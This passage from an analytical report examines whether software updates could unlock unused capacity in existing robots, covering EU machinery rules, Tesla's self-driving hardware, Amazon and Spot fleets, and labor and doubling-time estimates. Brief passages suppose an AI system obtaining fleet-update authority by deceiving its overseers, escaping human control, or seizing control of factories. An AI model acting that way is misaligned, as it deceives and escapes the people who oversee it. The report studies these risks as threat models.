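| Vehicles and heavy machines | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Only some | The owner or maker |

The best-connected machines are mostly not the ones with the most unused physical ability. Household robots can often be updated immediately, but new software would let them do little more than they do now. Many factory arms have neither a network connection nor cameras. Among the robots that software alone could plausibly improve, most full-size humanoids would probably pass the first three tests, but it is unknown what share of cobots are connected.

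### When new software needs new safety approval

After an update, the owner may have to show again that the robot is safe. The EU's Machinery Directive, which applies until January 2027, gives little guidance on when this is necessary. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, a "substantial modification" could require a new CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, but manufacturers, integrators and safety experts have to judge for themselves which changes count.

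The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, has a more precise definition. In the text from the Council of the EU (2023), a software change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

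Using a new controller to run a caged arm outside its cage would probably be a substantial modification, because the owner would have to add sensors that detect people and connect those sensors to the safety system. Teaching the same arm to sort a hundred new parts inside the cage probably wouldn't be one, because the cage would still protect everyone.

A business that makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. It has to reassess the machine and declare, on its sole responsibility, that the machine meets the requirements. This is a serious risk for an AI company that wants to sell one controller for robot arms from many makers. A robot maker that plans for new software from the start faces much less risk, so the rule favors updates from the maker.

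A separate safety controller can make approval easier. It can limit the arm's speed and stop the motors whenever a person comes too close. Because these protections don't depend on the AI model, engineers can replace the model without redesigning them. Yang and colleagues suggest measuring how many of a robot's intolerable hazards have a protection of this kind.

But even a slow, weak robot can hurt someone, depending on the tool it carries, as Devitt, Horne and colleagues point out in *Trust & Safety* (2021). If a cobot that used to move boxes starts using a knife, its old speed limit may no longer keep people safe.

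A further problem for humanoids is that the relevant safety standards are unfinished. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarizes a guide that examined five international safety standards for humanoid and legged robots, including one for industrial robots that have to keep their balance, and found that none had been published yet. The same humanoid may fall under different standards on a production line and in a service job, so an update that gives it a new job could change which rules apply.

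Devitt and colleagues expected frequent updates to make slow certification impractical. They suggested that software could check robots continuously instead, but noted that this would be difficult in places with poor communications, such as underground mines. In the EU, machines that go on sale from 20 January 2027 will have to log every intervention, authorized or not, in the software they need to operate safely, according to Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*.

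Security rules could make new robots easier to update. Makers of digital products in the EU have had new reporting duties since 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). Mattalian (2026) reports in *Universal Robots Embeds New Accessibility Features, Cybersecurity Platforms* that the cobot maker Universal Robots is building security and compliance features into its newest arms. A company that has to deal with security flaws needs a way to send fixes to robots it has already sold, and it could send a better controller the same way.

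### Customers who say no

A factory can refuse an update that the law allows, since a faulty one could stop the line. In 2018 FANUC estimated that its monitoring service had saved customers over 1,300 hours of unexpected stoppages, worth more than $4 million, or about $3,000 an hour. A plant that makes the same part all year also has little to gain from a more versatile controller. And the robot's maker may refuse to pay for a broken gearbox under warranty if the arm was running another company's software.

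These objections would weaken if the new controller were valuable enough. An owner who could use an arm for three more jobs might accept a day of lost production and some legal risk. The delay would still vary between factories, so an update that every robot could technically receive on the same day might take months to reach them all.

Robot makers use their own incompatible programming languages and command formats, which also slows the spread of new software. *Software-Defined Robotics* (Al-Bayaty, 2017) proposed a common layer through which a user could command one robot, a group or all of them, with each robot translating the commands into its maker's format. Al-Bayaty didn't test the idea on a real fleet, but ROS 2 now gives programmers a common way to connect to many makers' robots.

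### Who can command a whole fleet

The 2,000 warehouse robots in the earlier example all accept software signed with one company's key. If the customers have agreed to automatic updates, that company can change the software on all of them. No single company can do this with the world's welding arms, because different integrators wrote their programs and each plant decides when to change them.

A few companies already control some of the newer fleets. AGIBOT and Unitree made more than half of the humanoids in Counterpoint's count for 2025, although a laboratory that buys one can often install its own software. Amazon can update the robots it makes for its own warehouses without any customer's permission.

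Cloud companies could gain similar reach over robots from several makers. FANUC has connected its AI system directly to Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI platform for businesses, according to Compare the Cloud's *FANUC integrates Google Gemini into industrial robot systems*. FANUC has also demonstrated an AI agent that runs cobots and ordinary arms together from spoken or written instructions. Each factory decides whether to use such a service, but if many let the same remote model control their arms, whoever runs the model could change how all those arms behave.

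A state can order a company within its borders to send an update or withhold one. An AI system might have the authority to send updates because a company gave it the job of managing a fleet or releasing software, or it might get that authority by deceiving the people who have it. Some consumer robots also have security weaknesses that could affect whole fleets, according to *From bits to atoms*.

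Certification, warranties and customer consent would delay a law-abiding company that wants to keep its customers much more than a government in wartime or an AI system trying to escape human control. Staged testing is also optional for anyone who holds the signing key, although skipping it risks putting the same fault into every robot at once. A lack of cameras or network connections would delay anyone sending an update.

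People on site can still intervene, but how depends on where the controller runs. If a robot relies on a model in a distant data center, disconnecting it from the network should stop it. A robot that has already installed the new controller may keep working until someone presses the emergency stop or cuts the power.

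## What happened when existing fleets received new software

Several companies have sent new software to large fleets of machines, which gives some evidence of how much an update can add to existing hardware. The largest case is Tesla's. A car isn't a robot by IFR's definition, but it has motors, cameras, an onboard computer and a network connection. For years, Tesla told buyers that better software would one day let their cars drive themselves.

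### Tesla's promise of full self-driving

In October 2016, Tesla announced that every car it made from then on would have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability" and would be much safer than a car with a human driver. The cars had eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors and a forward radar. *All Tesla cars in production to now have full self-driving hardware* (Burgess, 2016) reported that the software was due in 2017. According to The Drive, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told reporters that the hardware was capable of "Level 5 autonomy", which means driving without human help anywhere a person could drive.

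This was in effect a claim that a hardware overhang existed, since customers would already own the cars when over-the-air updates made them driverless. Nobody could check the claim in 2016, because the computing power the cars needed depended on software nobody had written yet.

The teleoperation test wouldn't have shown whether the car's computer was fast enough either. If a person in another room can drive the car using only its cameras, its steering, brakes and cameras are good enough. But the operator's brain is doing the work that the onboard computer would otherwise do. A robot can therefore pass the test and still need a new computer before it can work alone.

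Tesla's car computers have twice been inadequate for its self-driving software. The first was Hardware 2, which Tesla replaced with Hardware 3 for free for customers who had bought the software, according to Quartz (2026). The second was Hardware 3 itself, which Tesla also built into new cars from 2019 to early 2023. About 4 million cars have it, and some of their owners paid up to $15,000 for the software.

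Tesla took more than a year to concede that Hardware 3 was inadequate too. In January 2025, Musk said the company would have to replace the computer for people who had bought the software, and that this would be "painful and difficult". In October 2025, chief financial officer Vaibhav Taneja told investors that Tesla had "not completely given up" on Hardware 3. Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026) reports that Tesla's shareholder letter for that quarter changed the company's statement that all its cars had self-driving hardware. In April 2026, Musk said that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability" for unsupervised driving. The cars would need new cameras as well as new computers.

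### Why an update could not fix the older cars

Musk's main explanation was memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read data from memory. A driving model must process new camera images many times a second. If the computer reads the whole model from memory each time, it can run the model at most $B/M$ times a second, where $B$ is the bandwidth in gigabytes per second and $M$ is the model's size in gigabytes.

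Tesla's published memory bandwidth was 68 gigabytes per second for Hardware 3 and 224 for its successor, Hardware 4, a ratio of about one to three. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said the real ratio was about one to eight. He blamed a circuit design from an outside supplier, which he said looked like a hardware defect, according to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026). His ratio would leave Hardware 3 with about 28 gigabytes per second. A model running ten times a second on Hardware 3 could then be no larger than 2.8 gigabytes, instead of the 6.8 that the published figure would allow. Hardware 4 allows 22.4 gigabytes.

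Anyone who had used Tesla's specifications to count cars ready for better software would therefore have overestimated the hardware in 4 million of them. Musk didn't say when Tesla discovered the problem. The defect probably isn't the whole explanation, because Tesla had previously said that self-driving needed more computing power than it expected, and a faster memory connection wouldn't improve the cameras.

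Replacing the parts takes a lot of manual labor. If each car took three hours, four million cars would need 12 million hours of work, enough to occupy 6,000 technicians for a year. Musk said that Tesla's service centers would be too slow and suggested building "microfactories" in large cities to do the work. In July 2026 he gave no update on that idea and said it would make more sense to fit a later computer. One candidate was a chip called AI5, but Electrek reports that the first AI5 chips will go to Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, so owners of the older cars would have to wait.

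In the meantime, Tesla has sent these cars v14 Lite, a reduced version of its driving software. At the December meeting, Musk also agreed to let the owners transfer the software they had bought to a new car and to give them a discount, but he gave no amount or date, according to 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026).

### What the newer Teslas can do

Tesla's newer cars may still turn out to be an overhang. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, reports that the company has delivered more than 10 million cars. Subtracting the 4 million with Hardware 3 leaves at most about 6 million with a newer computer. The actual number is somewhat lower because the total includes cars built before 2019.

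By the end of September 2026, customers had 1.74 million active subscriptions to the supervised version of Tesla's self-driving software. On 21 November Tesla began sending out a new version, v15, which still requires the driver to watch the road at all times. Supervised driving may be safer and less tiring, but every car still needs a driver, so an update can reach more than a million cars and save almost no human labor.

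Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, expects customers' cars to drive without supervision "somewhere around Q2 next year" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). He said they would run the same software as Tesla's robotaxis, some of which are ordinary Model Ys. Tesla also plans to let the first customers add their own Model Ys to the robotaxi fleet in the same quarter (Mehrotra, 2026, *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*).

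The robotaxis are the best evidence that the newer hardware is good enough. By December 2026 they were operating in eight cities in Texas and Florida and had driven 10 million miles without a driver, according to Tesla's robotaxi safety report. Tesla counted no injuries between 22 January and 18 October, but most of the 10 million miles came later. The total at the end of September was only about 2 million, which is too few to say much about rare, serious crashes. Operating in eight cities is also far short of Level 5, which requires a car to drive itself anywhere a person could.

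Tesla's behavior is another reason for caution. The company says Hardware 4 is sufficient for unsupervised driving, as it said of Hardware 3, but Electrek (2026) counted three revisions of the computer in about two years.

The overhang Tesla announced was partly real. The older cars could use better driver assistance but not the driverless software their owners had paid for. If the newer cars become driverless in 2027, millions of machines could gain a new ability within weeks, which would be close to the warehouse example but ten years later than Tesla originally expected. The labor would all be driving, which is only part of the 6 percent of work that Binder assigned to operating machines.

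### Amazon's warehouse fleet

In July 2025, when Amazon announced its millionth robot, it also introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the movements of robots in its warehouses. The model uses records of past movements to learn where robots are likely to get in each other's way. Amazon expected it to cut the fleet's travel time by 10 percent.

If a robot did nothing but travel, a 10 percent cut in travel time would let it make about 11 percent more trips. Across a million robots, that would be like adding 111,000 machines. If robots spent half their time waiting or being loaded, the gain would be about 5 percent. Both estimates are too high for the whole fleet, because some of Amazon's robots are arms that don't travel.

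Amazon still got a valuable result from software alone. DeepFleet recovered time the robots had been losing to congestion, but it gave them no new physical abilities, and they do the same job as before.

Amazon also has a newer AI model for robots, which was reportedly running on 500 machines in December 2026, or one in every 2,000 robots in its fleet. That number doesn't show whether Amazon updated old robots or installed the model on new ones, and only updates to old robots would be evidence of an overhang. But Amazon can update its robots without a customer's permission, so 500 would be surprisingly few if the model could already give a large part of the fleet useful new skills.

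### Spot as an inspector

Boston Dynamics' Spot is a four-legged robot that companies use to patrol industrial sites and photograph equipment. In 2026 Boston Dynamics connected it to Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google DeepMind model that interprets images from a robot's cameras. Spot could already walk up to a pressure gauge and photograph it. With the model, it can also read the gauge, so a person no longer has to look at every image.

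This is closer to a true overhang than DeepFleet, because Spot's legs and camera were already good enough for the job. A person could read the gauge from the same pictures, so Spot passes the teleoperation test for this task. Spot lacked the software to read the gauge, and that software can run on a distant computer after the robot has taken the picture, since a delay of several seconds does no harm.

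Inspection is also relevant to AI's infrastructure, since reading instruments, measuring and inspecting made up 8 percent of the labor in Binder's breakdown. But there are only thousands of Spots, and a robot that finds a leaking valve usually still needs a person to replace the valve.

### Heninger's search for earlier overhangs

Three companies are a small sample. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for overhangs across the history of technology. His post, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, concludes that there are none.

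Heninger used "overhang" for the jump in AI progress that might follow a temporary ban, because computer chips would keep improving while the ban lasted. He therefore looked for technologies with three features:

- Something external, such as a war or a law, stopped progress.
- An important input, such as engines for vehicles, kept improving.
- Progress was then unusually fast until it returned to the old trend.

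He examined several hundred graphs from two collections. One contained 21 case studies of possible jumps in technological progress, and the other had 135 entries, most tracking a technology's cost and production over time. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

Only the land speed record came close. Drivers kept raising the record until the Second World War halted attempts in 1939, and apart from a new record in 1947, there was little progress until 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, and private buyers could get them more easily after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before progress paused again. Heninger points out that few people put serious money into the record, so a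 more important technology might have started using jet engines sooner.

Optical cables fitted the pattern better, since their capacity stalled and then caught up with its earlier trend. The stall happened because the next generation needed three design changes at once, while most earlier generations had needed one. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, whenever physicists invented a new design. Heninger excluded both cases because the delay came from the technology itself.

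Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, looked like a promising example because industry kept improving during the ban and the government then lifted it completely. Heninger couldn't find comparable figures for the cost of alcohol before and after. But people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost.

He suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled workers move elsewhere during the ban, and the input may improve more slowly without a major customer. In his conclusion, which is milder than his summary, he still considers an overhang after an AI pause plausible but doesn't think people should expect one by default.

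### What his readers objected to

One reader thought "No" was too strong for a search that had found one partial match. Others thought several of the examples were overhangs. One argued that engineers have designed several generations of better nuclear reactors that companies have mostly not built. If regulators relaxed the rules, this reader expected growth to be slow while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, and then faster. That prediction is reasonable, but it also shows how an unused design differs from an unused machine, because companies would still have to build the better reactors after the rules changed.

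The most detailed objection was about warships. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited shipbuilding while aircraft kept improving, and the United States built an enormous fleet after the treaties ended. One reader calculated that American tonnage grew more than fivefold between 1940 and 1945. Heninger came to distrust the tonnage data behind this example, which seemed in places to be wrong by a factor of ten. The war also explains the growth more simply, since the country would have built many ships with or without a treaty.

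Another reader argued that overhangs are a normal part of technological development. Every invention needs several ingredients, and those that arrive early go unused until the last one is ready. Steam power, for instance, first needed better metalworking and physics. Heninger answered that this process can look like a pause followed by catching up, but has a different mechanism.

For robots, though, the mechanism Heninger set aside is the relevant one. Better robot software is late because it is hard to write, not because a government banned it, so a robotics overhang would belong with the optical cables he excluded rather than with Prohibition. He also measured how fast a technology improved after a delay and didn't examine whether new software could make existing machines do more. Using the jet engine required building a new car, and each new accelerator design required building a new accelerator,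 but a better controller would run on robot arms already in factories.

Heninger's answer is therefore good evidence against assuming that progress always catches up after a pause, but weak evidence about whether an update can improve existing robots. The jet car is a useful comparison in one way, because its engine, like the graphics chips that later ran language models, was made for one purpose and turned out to suit another. Even so, about five years passed between the Boeing 707 entering service and the first jet-powered record.

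### Why some upgrades were quick

| Fleet | What the machines already did | What new software added | Size of the fleet | New hardware needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla cars with Hardware 3 | Drove with a person at the wheel | Better driver assistance | About 4 million | Yes, for driving unsupervised |
| Newer Tesla cars | The same | Supervised driving so far | At most about 6 million | No, according to Tesla |
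| Amazon's warehouse robots | Carried and sorted goods | Shorter travel times | About 1 million | No |
| Spot | Walked around sites and took pictures | Interpretation of the pictures | Thousands | No |

Amazon and Boston Dynamics improved work that their robots were already doing. DeepFleet required robots that could follow a route, and Gemini Robotics-ER required a robot that could take a clear picture. Years of daily use had shown that each company's robots could do what its software required. Tesla promised a job that none of its cars had ever done alone, and it did so before anyone knew how large the software would be.

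Where the software ran also mattered. A central system can plan routes for a whole warehouse, and a data center can analyze Spot's photographs. If the model grows, the company can move it to a bigger computer without modifying the robots. A Tesla at highway speed can't wait for a distant computer or depend on a mobile signal, so its driving model has to be small enough to run on the computer installed at the factory.

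Mistakes also did less harm at Amazon and Boston Dynamics. If DeepFleet chooses a poor route, a shelf arrives a few seconds late. If a gauge reading looks suspicious, a person can check it against the photograph. A driving error can kill someone, so Tesla's software has to be extremely reliable before it replaces any labor. Even if it makes only one error in 10,000 miles, a driver has to watch the road the whole time to catch it.

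The prospects for robot arms lie somewhere between these cases. Assembling pumps would be a new job for a welding arm, as driving alone was for Tesla's cars, and a company that promised it before testing could be just as wrong. But an arm bolted to the floor can usually stop when its controller has low confidence, and it can take commands from a distant computer. Humanoids are more like cars because they must balance using onboard computers.

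## How much labor an update would add, and how quickly the gap would close

An update that works on many robots could still add little labor if most of those robots are busy, slow or often broken. Effective labor expresses robot work as the number of full-time human workers who would do the same amount. For one class of robot, such as factory arms, the effective labor that an update adds is:

machines × share controllable × share of time not already usefully employed × hours relative to a human × speed relative to a human × share of time in working order

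The total is the sum over all classes of robot:

$$L = \sum_i N_i \, c_i \, f_i \, h_i \, s_i \, w_i$$

$N_i$ is the number of machines in class $i$, and the other letters stand for the other five factors in the same order.

The robot industry has started to use a similar measure. In October, AGIBOT (2026) introduced the Worken, a unit equal to one effective hour of robot work. To count Workens, the company multiplies the number of robots on the job by the hours they work without human control and by their output compared with a person's (胡淑娟, 2026, *给机器人算“绩效”*). *World’s Biggest Humanoid Robot Maker Wants To Change How We Measure Robot* (Koetsier, 2026) likens this to the full-time-equivalent count that finance departments use for staff.

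AGIBOT's largest published count is 33,480 Worken for 300 robots that entertain visitors at a Chinese theme park, or about 112 hours each. If that covers the five weeks since the robots started in late September, each did roughly 0.6 of a full-time job, because an employee would have worked about 190 hours. It is hard to say, though, how many people an entertainment robot replaces. Worken also measure only work already done, so predicting the effect of an update requires estimating what share of robots can use it and what share of their time is free.

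### What goes into each factor

The machine counts are the ones discussed earlier, about 5 million factory arms and 50,000 humanoids. The share that counts as controllable hardware is fairly high for humanoids and unknown for factory arms.

A new controller adds no labor during hours when an arm would have been welding anyway, so the gain depends on how much free time robots have. An arm that already works two shifts out of three has about a third of its time to spare. Most humanoids give performances, collect data or stand in laboratories, so nearly all their time is available for other work.

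A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a robot that never stopped would work 4.4 times as long. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) uses that maximum to price a robot's work, but notes that equipment has to cool down, cutting tools wear out and machines need maintenance. Forethought uses a factor of 3, equivalent to three eight-hour shifts every working day.

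Robots' speed relative to human workers varies widely between tasks. A reporter for 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) watched a humanoid from the sewing-technology company Aitu take ten seconds to bring a piece of fabric to a table. The company's chief executive said it worked at 20 to 30 percent of human efficiency. But Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes the G2 robot tapping holes in aluminum seat-belt parts up to about 1.4 times as fast as a worker, taking as little as 12.9 seconds compared with the worker's 18 or so.

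The last factor depends on how long a robot runs between breakdowns and how long each repair takes:

$$w = \frac{\text{running time}}{\text{running time} + \text{repair time}}$$

A robot that runs for seven days and then spends three days in the workshop is in working order 70 percent of the time. An AGIBOT press release carried by the news agency AAP reports that one deployment lost less than 4 percent of its time to stoppages, which would mean the robots were in working order more than 96 percent of the time. But the company had accumulated only about 140 hours of continuous running, or six days, which is too short to show how the robots' motors and gears wear.

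### A cautious case and a generous case

The inputs below are illustrations, since nobody has measured most of them.

| Factor | Arms, cautious | Humanoids, cautious | Both, generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 5 million | 50,000 | 5.05 million |
| Share controllable | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share of time free | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Hours relative to a human | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Speed relative to a human | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
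| Share of time in working order | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| **Added effective labor** | **about 200,000 workers** | **about 25,000 workers** | **about 10.9 million workers** |

In the cautious case, an update can reach 500,000 of the 5 million arms, which is about the highest plausible number of cobots. Their unused time is equivalent to 150,000 completely unused arms. Running three shifts, those arms would work as many hours as 450,000 people. Because they work at half human speed and are broken a tenth of the time, they would do the work of about 200,000 people.

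If 20 million people now sustain the world's AI systems, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions, the cautious update would replace about 1 percent of them and the generous one about 55 percent. Both totals are tiny compared with the number of people who do physical work, which Denain and Rivière (2026) put in the billions in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI. Even if only two billion people did such work, the generous total would be about half of 1 percent of them.

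The generous case also assumes that factories would take their robot arms off their current work, so most of the labor it counts is diverted rather than added. Every car plant, for example, might have to stop welding and start making transformers. A government might order that in a war, and so might an AI system that had seized control. Ordinary owners would switch only if the new work paid better.

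### Which inputs matter most

The generous total is 48 times the cautious one, almost entirely because of the arms. Raising their controllable share from 0.1 to 0.8 multiplies their labor by 8, freeing all their time by 3.3, and bringing them up to human speed by 2.

Humanoids barely affect the result. China's industry ministry expects the country to make more than 100,000 of them in 2026, according to 胡, well above Counterpoint's shipment figures. Even 150,000 humanoids worldwide would add only another 50,000 workers to the cautious case. AGIBOT's president, Peng Zhihui, says that building more robots doesn't mean the world has gained a matching amount of productive work.

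So the total depends mainly on what share of factory arms a new controller could reach, which is also one of the least certain inputs. That share could rise quickly, however. Raising it from 10 to 80 percent would mean fitting 3.5 million arms with cameras and network connections, which would take 14,000 technicians about a year if each could do one arm a day. That would be slower than a software update alone, but much faster than building 3.5 million new arms. The estimate is optimistic for the oldest arms, which may also need new control hardware, force sensors and safety equipment.

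### Plenty of arms and too few repairers

Adding up workers hides what kind of work they do. Suppose a power plant needs 60 people to operate it, 30 to move materials and 10 to make repairs. If new robots can do the work of 200 material handlers, the formula adds 200 workers, but the plant can use only 30 of them and still needs 70 people for operation and repairs.

Economists say that tasks like these are complements, because each is worth little without the others. A better total would count robot labor only up to the amount each task needs:

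$$L_{\text{useful}} = \sum_k \min(L_k, R_k)$$

$L_k$ is the robot labor available for task $k$ and $R_k$ is the labor the task requires.

If the 20 million people who sustain AI do a mix of work similar to that in Binder's pared-down economy, a rough estimate is that 6.6 million of them do manual work, including 3.3 million in factories and 1.2 million in repair.

In the generous case, the robots supply the labor of far more than 6.6 million workers. But nearly all of it comes from arms bolted to factory floors, so more than 7 million of the 10.8 million workers' worth of labor they represent would go unused. The humanoids, which could walk to a broken machine, supply the labor of 108,000 workers, about 9 percent of what repairs would need, assuming their hands are good enough for the job. In the cautious case, they cover 2 percent.

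### The missing 1 percent

Lee expects this problem to persist even after robots become much better. He argues that for most tasks, a simple machine can do 90 percent of the work more cheaply than a humanoid if a person sets a box of parts next to it. He therefore expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and keep people for the rest. His mine in Chile needs somebody on site even if that person has almost nothing to do.

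A small share of the labor can therefore require a large number of people. If the 20 million workers are spread across 200,000 sites, with 100 at each, and robots take over 99 percent of the work, the remaining 1 percent is one person's work per site, or 200,000 people in all. But if a breakdown can happen at any hour, someone has to be at each site for all 168 hours of the week. That takes more than four people per site working 40 hours each, or over 800,000 in total. Repair crews that travel between sites would reduce the total, but only where repairs can wait.

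Cotra asked Lee whether millions of robots and only thousands of people could sustain a reasonably large AI population. Lee said no, because he thought the jobs were too scattered. He wasn't sure whether it would take millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people. But he agreed that people wearing cameras and earpieces could take all their instructions from an AI a decade or more before robots could replace them.

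If 20 million people do the work today, these are the shares that machines would have to take over to bring the number down:

| People still needed | Share of the labor automated |
|---|---|
| 9 million (generous case) | 55% |
| 1 million | 95% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.95% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% |

Responding to worries about the last few tasks, Binder argues that if people have to do only one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because everyone who used to do the other 19 can switch to the remaining one. He expects that someone will probably have automated that task too by then.

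This is a good answer to the claim that a few hard-to-automate tasks would prevent rapid economic growth. But the growth wouldn't make AI systems independent, because the whole 20-fold increase relies on people who are alive and willing to work. In Cotra's test everyone has died, so nobody would be left to do the twentieth task.

The loss wouldn't always be immediately fatal. A data center can run for a while with some failed servers, and the remaining robots might use that time to build whatever they lacked. The time available would depend on which task is missing. Cotra expects an ambiguous period when AI does most of the research, many robots are at work, people still do odd jobs throughout the industry, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are.

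### Robots that wear out

Lee's other main objection is durability. He says a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days.

Repairs could consume much or all of the labor a robot saves. With the formula's cautious inputs, a humanoid that breaks down after a week has done about 35 hours of human-equivalent work, because it is slow. If the repair takes a technician eight hours, it cancels almost a quarter of that gain. If it takes a full working week, the robot has saved no labor. Robots could eventually repair one another, but repair is the kind of work they are worst equipped for.

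Robots need attention for reasons besides breakdowns. AGIBOT's theme-park robots run out of battery, get damaged and need new programs, and children sometimes hug them. According to 胡, the company at first needed one employee for every robot. One employee now looks after three, and AGIBOT hopes to reach ten by the end of 2026. If each robot does 0.6 of one person's work, 300 robots do the work of 180 people. At three robots per employee, they need 100 people to look after them, so the net gain is 80 workers. Peng says robots will never spread widely if each one comes with a "nanny".

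As a precedent, Lee describes Starship, a company whose delivery robots carry lunches along sidewalks at four miles an hour. They worked well when he visited six years earlier, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but since the company didn't need a technological breakthrough, he suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins held it back.

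Cotra replied by asking what would follow if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production doubled each year. Lee accepted that falling costs are predictable once mass production starts, but said repair costs are a separate problem. Cotra could fairly answer that the owners of AI infrastructure have much more to gain than a lunch-delivery company. Sidewalk robots compete with cheap human labor for a few dollars per trip, whereas the owner of a chip factory or data center might accept expensive repairs if a worker shortage was slowing its growth.

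### From 99 to 99.99 percent

The more reliable robots are, the fewer people have to stand by to fix their failures. Xinhua reports a trial in which a G2 robot at an electronics manufacturer completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. At that pace, a robot with a 99 percent success rate would fail about 23 times per shift. If each failure took a person three minutes to fix, one person could look after about seven robots. At 99.99 percent, a robot would fail once every four or five shifts, and one person could look after about 700.

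An error-free run of 2,283 tasks is good evidence for a success rate above 99.8 percent. Demonstrating 99.99 percent would take about 30,000 consecutive tasks without an error, or 13 shifts. That level of reliability can therefore be measured quickly at one workstation, but reaching it takes much longer because the remaining failures have many rare causes. Xinhua mentions reflections and dust that disrupt a robot's perception, and materials that the robot has never handled.

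Lee thinks this stage is very hard to forecast. He says the software of the robotaxi company Waymo already handled 99 percent of situations correctly about ten years ago, but people found it very difficult to predict from the trend when it would reach 99.99 percent. Even with software that works, Waymo needs years to expand.

He sees a similar problem in unwritten knowledge. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine from failing. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

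Cotra offers two answers. First, companies have a strong financial reason to automate that work, so they will probably have trained AI systems on it before anyone's life or independence depends on it. Second, AI systems may become so good at learning that they can cope with unfamiliar problems by reading, experimenting and improving after a poor first attempt.

Her second answer implies that the share of failures requiring a person matters more than the total number of failures. A robot that drops one part in a hundred but always picks it up again needs no help. Better reasoning could sharply reduce the share that requires a person without making the robot's hands any steadier. But trial and error works only where mistakes do little harm. A robot can practice more safely on a jammed conveyor than on a high-voltage transformer.

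### How long the rest would take

Once an update has added all the labor it can, further growth has to come from new robots. If the stock of robot labor doubles every $D$ years, the time to grow from $L_0$ workers to a target of $L^*$ is:

$$T = D \times \log_2 \frac{L^*}{L_0}$$

To reach 20 million workers, the cautious case needs about 6.5 doublings and the generous case 0.9.

| Doubling time | From the cautious case | From the generous case |
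|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 1 year | 6.5 years | 11 months |
| 2 years | 13 years | 1.8 years |
| 6 years | 39 years | 5.3 years |

An overhang matters most when factories are slow to build robots, because the time it saves is the number of doublings skipped multiplied by the time each doubling takes. The generous case is 5.6 doublings ahead of the cautious one. If the number of robots doubles every six years, that lead saves more than 30 years, but if it doubles every six months, the lead saves less than three.

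The latest doubling of the world's robot population took six years, according to Forethought. A breakthrough in software would probably speed this up, because far more customers would want robots. Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges in demand, mostly in wartime. American production of fighter planes had been growing by a quarter each year before the Second World War surge, then nearly tripled each year. In the most comparable cases, the multiple by which production grew each year rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The same increase for robots would make production of established types, such as arms, double every 10 to 16 months.

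Denain and Rivière estimate that new factories would still take six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. For humanoids, the scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Even if robot makers bought the entire world supply, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

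If the surge in demand began at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the industry could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At the cautious speed and reliability, three million would supply the labor of about 1.9 million workers, more than eight times the labor the cautious update would add to all existing machines. New production would soon matter more than the overhang. Their estimate leaves out robots that help build robots and AI that manages the expansion better than people could.

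### Forethought's one-year doubling time

Forethought asks how fast robots could multiply with today's physical technology if AI labor were cheap and plentiful and AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies. Two rough calculations both give about a year.

The first is based on how quickly factories could produce more factories. If a factory worth $1 billion produces $500 million of value a year, it takes two years to produce its own worth. American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which also gives a doubling time of about two years. New factories take time to build, and labor costs money, but Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to outweigh both. It then assumes that very capable AI management would make production two to four times faster, which reduces the doubling time to a year or less.

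This calculation is simple, but it assumes that all of manufacturing could switch to making machinery as productively as it now makes everything else, including food and medicine. It also relies heavily on the gain from better management, which is a guess.

Forethought also estimates how soon a humanoid's work could pay for another humanoid. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that the robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, which makes its work worth $240,000 a year. If a humanoid costs $100,000, that work would pay for another one in five months.

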